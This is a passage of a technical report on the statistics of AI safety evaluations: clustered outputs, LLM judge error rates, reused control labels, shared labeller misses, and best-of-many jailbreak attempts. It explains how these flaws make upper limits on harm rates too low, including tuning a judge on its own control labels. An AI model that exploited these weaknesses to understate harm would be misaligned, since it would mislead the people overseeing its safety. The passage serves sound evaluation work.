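If the control subset is random, the judge's error rates on it differ from those on the evaluated outputs only by chance. The upper limit can still be too low if the outputs are not independent, because the likelihood multiplies their individual probabilities. Shen and colleagues state in a footnote that they assume independence for both of their samples. Evaluators often break this assumption by sampling many responses to each prompt. The limit can also be too low if evaluators tune the judge on the same labels that measure its errors, rely on labellers who miss the same harm as the judge, or use the judge's verdicts to choose which outputs count.

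### Many outputs from each prompt

Suppose an evaluator writes 200 prompts and samples 50 responses to each, which makes 10,000 outputs. Some prompts lead to harm more often than others, so two responses to the same prompt tend to be more alike than responses to different prompts. Let r be the correlation between the true labels of two outputs from the same prompt. The average of g outputs from one prompt then has variance

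[θ(1 − θ)/g] × [1 + (g − 1)r].

The first bracket is the variance for independent outputs. The second, called the design effect, comes from the covariances between outputs. With g = 50 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 10,000 outputs carry about as much information as 640 independent ones. Sampling more responses to the same 200 prompts would raise that number only slightly, to at most 200/0.3, or about 670.

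When harm is rare, a correlation of 0.3 means that a few prompts cause most of it. For example, suppose one prompt in 300 leads to harm in 30% of responses and the others never do. The harm rate is then 0.1% and the correlation is 0.3. The chance that none of the evaluator's 200 prompts is dangerous is 51%. In that case, people could label all 10,000 outputs and find nothing harmful, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03%. This "95%" limit would therefore be at or above the true harm rate only about 49% of the time.

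Correlations this large occur in practice, although the available measurements don't cover harm rates. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured a within-prompt correlation of 0.258 with about 20 outputs per prompt, so its 2,400 outputs gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 between mathematics problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.04 between programming tasks from the same code repository. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), clustering made almost no difference to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, because users rarely enter the same prompt twice.

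Datasets do not always identify their clusters. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and found that several widely used benchmarks had smaller effective sample sizes than standard methods assume.

### Standard errors and limits for clustered outputs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require an estimate of r. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each output's score, adds up the differences within each prompt, and squares each total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of outputs. If outputs from the same prompt tend to score above or below average together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On three benchmarks in the paper, the clustered standard errors were 1.10,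 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that they gave intervals with too little coverage on small benchmarks. A Bayesian model in which each cluster had its own success rate did better. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts, has a similar weakness. In Qiu's tests, its coverage was 85% with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories and 0% with one, because resampling a single repository can't show how repositories differ. Qiu got coverage of 93% to 98% by estimating the correlation within clusters from earlier results and widening ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect.

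If labellers find nothing harmful, both the clustered standard error and the bootstrap give a margin of zero. The data also contain no information about r, so the evaluator has to get it from elsewhere. One option is a random-effects model, in which each prompt has its own harm rate drawn from a common distribution. If that distribution is a beta, the number of harmful outputs per prompt is beta-binomial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends the beta-binomial model over putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula, and notes that clustering always makes a result of no harm more likely.

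The table gives upper limits for 10,000 harmless outputs from 200 prompts.

| Method | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| All outputs treated as independent | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial with r = 0.3 | 0.19% |
| Sample size divided by the design effect, r = 0.3 | 0.47% |
| One random output from each prompt | 1.5% |

The beta-binomial limit depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on r. If the harm comes from a few prompts that each produce it 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, the limit should be about 0.45%. That is the least favourable case for this r, so dividing by the design effect is safer. The last row needs no assumption about r, because outputs from different randomly chosen prompts are independent.

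All of this assumes that the 200 prompts are a sample from a larger set. If the safety claim covers only those 200 prompts, differences between them are not a source of sampling error, and the limit of 0.03% is valid. A developer can therefore make a much stronger claim about a fixed list of prompts than about similar prompts that aren't on it.

### Clustering in the control sample

A judge's mistakes can also cluster. If one prompt usually produces refusals that describe the danger, the judge may flag most of them as harmful. Clustered false alarms make the estimate of f, the false-positive rate, less certain than it would be with the same number of independent labels.

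In the running example with a separate control sample, the judge flagged 27 of 980 harmless control outputs and 900 of 20,000 judge-only outputs, and the upper limit was 3.0%. Suppose the outputs came in groups of 20 per prompt and the judge's verdicts within a group had a correlation of 0.2, which gives a design effect of 4.8. An approximate correction divides each sample's part of the log-likelihood by that sample's design effect. Correcting only the judge-only sample raises the limit to about 3.2%, while correcting only the control sample raises it to about 3.8%. The smaller control sample has more effect because most of the uncertainty already comes from it.

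The true-positive rate, t, has the same problem if the harmful outputs come from a few prompts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a classifier that was right 90% of the time on texts by different people, with about 30 texts per person and a correlation of about 0.1. With 20 people, an interval based on the effective sample size had 93.0% coverage, or 94.7% after a further adjustment for the small number of people. The cluster bootstrap's coverage was below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people.

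If the control subset is random, outputs from one prompt can end up in both samples, so the samples are not independent and their likelihoods shouldn't be multiplied. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) studied this problem for PPI++ with data from television news, where a face-recognition system identified the politicians on screen. Intervals that ignored the clusters had coverage below 60%. The paper derived a standard error that first combines everything known about each cluster, labelled or not, and it could bring coverage up to 95%. If there are many prompts, an evaluator can use the same standard error for the joint fit, which is a PPI++ estimate with a particular weight on the judge.

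Evaluators can avoid much of the loss by spreading the human labels over more prompts. With r = 0.3, 1,000 labels are worth about 64 independent ones if they cover 50 outputs from each of 20 prompts, about 455 if they cover five from each of 200 prompts, and the full 1,000 if they cover one from each of 1,000 prompts.

### Using the same control labels twice

An evaluator often tries several judges, or several versions of a judge's instructions, and keeps the one that agrees best with the human labels. If the evaluator then estimates t and f from the same labels, the chosen judge will look better than it is. Suppose ten versions of a judge each catch 80% of harmful outputs, and the evaluator tests all of them on the same 20 harmful control outputs. If their mistakes are independent, the best version will catch about 18.5 of the 20 on average, so its measured t will be about 93%. If false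 alarms are negligible, this makes the estimated harm rate about 14% too low.

Choosing the best of several judge versions also makes the exact lower limit on t less reliable. The limit exceeds the true value of 80% only if a judge catches all 20 outputs. The chance of that is 1.2% for one version and 11% for the best of ten. Real versions of a judge share many of their mistakes, so the increase would usually be smaller. Choosing the version with the fewest false alarms is less dangerous, because underestimating f makes the estimated harm rate too high.

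Choosing a judge by the final result is worse. If an evaluator computes a 95% upper limit with each of ten judges and reports the lowest, the chance that the reported limit is below the true rate can reach 40%.

*Noisy but Valid* says that evaluators must choose the judge on a separate validation set. If they have to reuse the control sample, it recommends a standard adjustment such as Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error probability by the number of judges tried. With ten judges, the error probability for each limit falls from 5% to 0.5%. If labellers find no harmful outputs among n, the human-only limit then rises from 3.0/n to 5.3/n.

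Bonferroni's adjustment works only if the evaluator can list all the versions in advance, so it doesn't work if someone reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites its instructions until the mistakes disappear. In the extreme case, the evaluator puts the control outputs and their labels into the judge's instructions as examples. The judge may then get all of them right. If it does, the joint fit will set the harm rate equal to the flagged share. If the judge catches only 60% of the harm in new outputs and raises no false alarms, the estimate will be about 40% too low.

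An evaluator can also use the same labels twice in a single fit, which breaks the physicists' rule that constraint terms must come from separate measurements. This happens when the likelihood includes both the control counts and constraint terms for t and f derived from those counts, so that 1,000 labels count as 2,000. In the running example with a separate control sample, this double counting lowers the upper limit from 3.0% to about 2.7% without any new information.

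*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) shows the same effect in an experiment that combined repeated verdicts from language-model judges with true labels for some of the items. Giving the labelled items extra weight narrowed the average interval from 0.29 to 0.17 but did not reduce the average error of the estimates.

The constrained fit of Shen and colleagues reuses the control labels in a milder way, by taking its ranges for t and f from them. In the running example with a random control subset, the ranges would barely matter, because f is 2.31% at the joint fit's upper limit, just inside the default range, which starts at about 2.3%. With a separate control sample, the range would exclude some of the values that determine the limit. An evaluator who wants such constraints can take them from an older control sample and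 allow for any change in the judge's error rates.

### When the human labels are wrong

The harm rate was defined by what careful labellers would call harmful, but real labellers may be hurried or lack the expertise to recognise, for example, a dangerous chemistry procedure. If they miss harmful outputs, the effect on t depends on whether the judge misses the same ones.

The table shows two ways labellers and a judge might classify 100 truly harmful outputs. In both, the labellers recognise 80 and the judge flags 70, so the true value of t is 70%.

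| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the harm | 56 | 70 |
| Only the labellers catch it | 24 | 10 |
| Only the judge catches it | 14 | 0 |
| Both miss it | 6 | 20 |
| Measured t | 56/80 = 70% | 70/80 = 87.5% |

The 80 outputs that the labellers recognise are a fair test of the judge if the misses are independent, but if the misses are shared, the test leaves out the hardest cases and the estimate of t is too high. Suppose these outputs form part of a separate control sample, the judge raises no false alarms, and the true harm rate is 1%. The judge flags about 700 of 100,000 outputs. The 95% upper limit is then 1.16% with independent misses, but with shared misses it is 0.88%, which is below the true rate. A random control subset doesn't solve the problem, because the joint fit estimates the share of outputs that the labellers call harmful, which is 0.8% in both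 cases.

Labellers' false alarms make the limit too high instead. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, a labeller who wrongly calls 1 in 100 harmless outputs harmful will report a rate of about 1.1%.

In the jailbreak audit by Schwinn and colleagues, reviewers disagreed with about 5% of the hired labellers' decisions. Erez and colleagues checked their reference judge against human labels for 200 responses and found disagreement on 14, or 7%. The judge reported a successful attack in ten of the 14, and the human in the other four. The paper's first author supplied all the human labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how often a second person would have disagreed. These disagreement rates don't matter much if half the outputs are harmful, but they are many times larger than a harm rate of 0.1%.

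### Estimating error rates without a perfect label

*Noisy but Valid* suggests that subjective tasks such as safety may require treating the truth as a latent variable, one that nobody observes directly. Epidemiologists have long done this with latent-class models. In such a model, each output is truly harmful or harmless, and both the labeller and the judge sometimes misclassify it.

Let t and f be the judge's error rates, and let tₕ and fₕ be the corresponding rates for the labeller. If their errors are independent once the true class is known, the probability that both call an output harmful is

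θ·t·tₕ + (1 − θ)·f·fₕ.

The other three combinations have similar formulas. The four probabilities sum to one, so the data provide only three independent numbers for the model's five unknowns. Many sets of parameter values fit the data equally well, so the parameters are not identified.

In 1980 Hui and Walter showed how to solve this problem by using two populations with different rates of the condition. The second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own harm rate, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. An evaluator could use responses to direct requests as one population and responses to jailbreaks as the other. Both the labeller and the judge must also be more likely to report harm when it is present than when it is absent, since otherwise "harmful" and "harmless" could be swapped in the model.

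The method requires the same error rates in both populations, but a judge's error rates often differ between attacks. It also requires the labeller's errors to be independent of the judge's. In the column with shared misses, the labeller and the judge agree that 20 harmful outputs are harmless. Nothing in their verdicts distinguishes these outputs from harmless ones, so the model will classify most of them as harmless.

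Adding a third labeller would identify the model with one population, because three yes-or-no labels supply seven numbers for seven unknowns. Using other language models as the extra labellers is a problem because their errors are correlated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, several times the usual figure for human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. None of these studies tested safety judges,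 but Schwinn and colleagues found that such judges often fail together.

Asking one judge repeatedly is even less informative. Zhang and Martinez had each of seven judges decide ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, producing 52,500 verdicts. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts from one judge were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In all 42 settings tested, a latent-class model that assumed independent verdicts underestimated the judges' total error rate, and its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers didn't contain the value from human labels.

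They then added a parameter for the correlation. The resulting model is identifiable for almost all parameter values if each item has at least five verdicts. Coverage for the share of right answers and for the false acceptance rate rose to about 90% on the balanced set, but in simulations with a correlation of 0.9, coverage for the total error rate was still only 36% with ten verdicts per item. True labels for a tenth of the items improved estimates of the share of right answers much more. In the settings where judges were better than chance, these labels reduced the average error in that share from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. This probably overstates the benefit, because the labelled items were chosen to match the overall share of right answers. A latent-class model is therefore better for correcting human labels than for replacing them.

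### Predicting the harm that everyone missed

Particle physicists use a similar independence assumption in the ABCD method, which estimates background from data. They choose two variables and divide each into two ranges, which sorts the events into four regions. Region A contains most of the signal, and regions B, C and D contain almost none. If the two variables are independent for background events, the ratio of A to B equals the ratio of C to D. The expected background in A is therefore

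A = B × C/D.

The same calculation can predict how many harmful outputs both the labellers and the judge missed. An expert first re-reads the outputs on which they disagree, and those that both called harmful, to confirm which are truly harmful. The number missed by both should then be

(only the labellers caught) × (only the judge caught)/(both caught).

For the column with independent misses, this gives 24 × 14/56 = 6, which is right. With shared misses it gives 10 × 0/70 = 0, although the true number is 20. An expert who settles the disagreements corrects individual labels, but can't find harmful outputs that every labeller missed.

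Physicists check the independence assumption in validation regions or simulated events, where they know the background. An evaluator can do the equivalent by planting outputs that experts have confirmed to be harmful among those that the labellers and the judge read. If the labellers miss 20% of the planted outputs, the judge misses 30% and both miss 6%, the errors look independent, since 6% is 20% of 30%. If the overlap is 20% instead, the judge has missed every output that the labellers missed, and the errors are plainly not independent. The counts can enter the likelihood as another control sample, with separate parameters for the labellers' misses and the shared ones. The planted outputs have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, because blatant examples would make both the labellers and the judge look more accurate than they are.

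### Counting an attack as successful if the judge flags any attempt

When an evaluation reports the share of requests for which at least one of many attempts succeeded, false alarms add up over the attempts. With an f of 1%, the chance of at least one flag in 100 harmless attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The evaluator therefore needs a likelihood whose unit is the request. Let ψ be the share of requests for which at least one attempt is truly harmful. Let T be the probability that the judge flags at least one attempt at such a request, and F the probability that it does so when all attempts are harmless. The expected share of requests with a flag is

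F + (T − F)ψ,

which is the same line as for single outputs. With F at 63%, however, the line is nearly flat. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 200 requests and the judge flags at least one attempt at 63% of them. The best estimate of ψ is zero, but even if the evaluator knows that F is 63% and T is 100%, the 95% upper limit is about 15%.

F can't be calculated from f alone, because the calculation above assumes that false alarms are independent. If the judge wrongly flags every response to 1% of requests and raises no other false alarms, f and F are both 1%. For 100 attempts and an f of 1%, F could be anywhere from 1% to 63%. To measure F, people have to label every attempt at some requests, not just a random selection of outputs.

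Qiu's results also suggest that a correction that works for single attempts may fail for the best of many attempts. Widening the intervals for clustering gave nearly the right coverage for the chance that one attempt solves a problem. But when the problems came from ten templates, coverage was only 76% for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts solves it.

The number of flags per request is more informative than whether there were any. If false alarms are independent and the false-alarm rate f is 1%, a request with 100 harmless attempts has a 0.3% chance of getting five or more flags. A request that leads to harm in 20% of attempts will almost always get at least five. If none of 200 randomly chosen requests gets five or more flags, the evaluator can conclude that at most about 1.5% of requests lead to harm in 20% or more of attempts. A five-flag threshold would usually miss a request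 that leads to harm once in 100 attempts.

Readers can't always tell whether a published figure is a rate per prompt or a rate per response. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many of them were harmful. The rate per prompt is therefore about 1.2%, but readers can't work out the rate per response.

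### Outputs that the judge has selected

Some attacks stop at the first flagged attempt, and people then check only that output. Consider a request that leads to harm in 1% of attempts, and a judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs (t = 0.9) and 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01). Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63%. But the first flag is a false alarm slightly more than half the time, and the attack then stops before it can produce any later harmful output. The chance that people confirm a harmful output is therefore about 41%. If the attack makes all 100 attempts and people check every flagged output, the chance rises to about 60%. The remaining harmful outputs are unflagged, so people also have to label some unflagged outputs if the evaluator wants an upper limit.

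Selecting outputs because the judge flagged them also makes the flag useless as evidence about which of them are harmful, since they all have it. Running the judge again adds little new evidence because its repeated verdicts agree too often. A human label avoids this problem, provided the labeller doesn't know the judge's verdict.

If an attacker uses each response to decide what to try next, the attempts are not independent, so their number is the wrong sample size. Kaur argues that a series of 100 such attempts is one trial. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning with no shared information and, for example, a different person or random seed. By the rule of three, setting an upper limit of 1% on the chance that such a series succeeds would take about 300 independent series, all unsuccessful.
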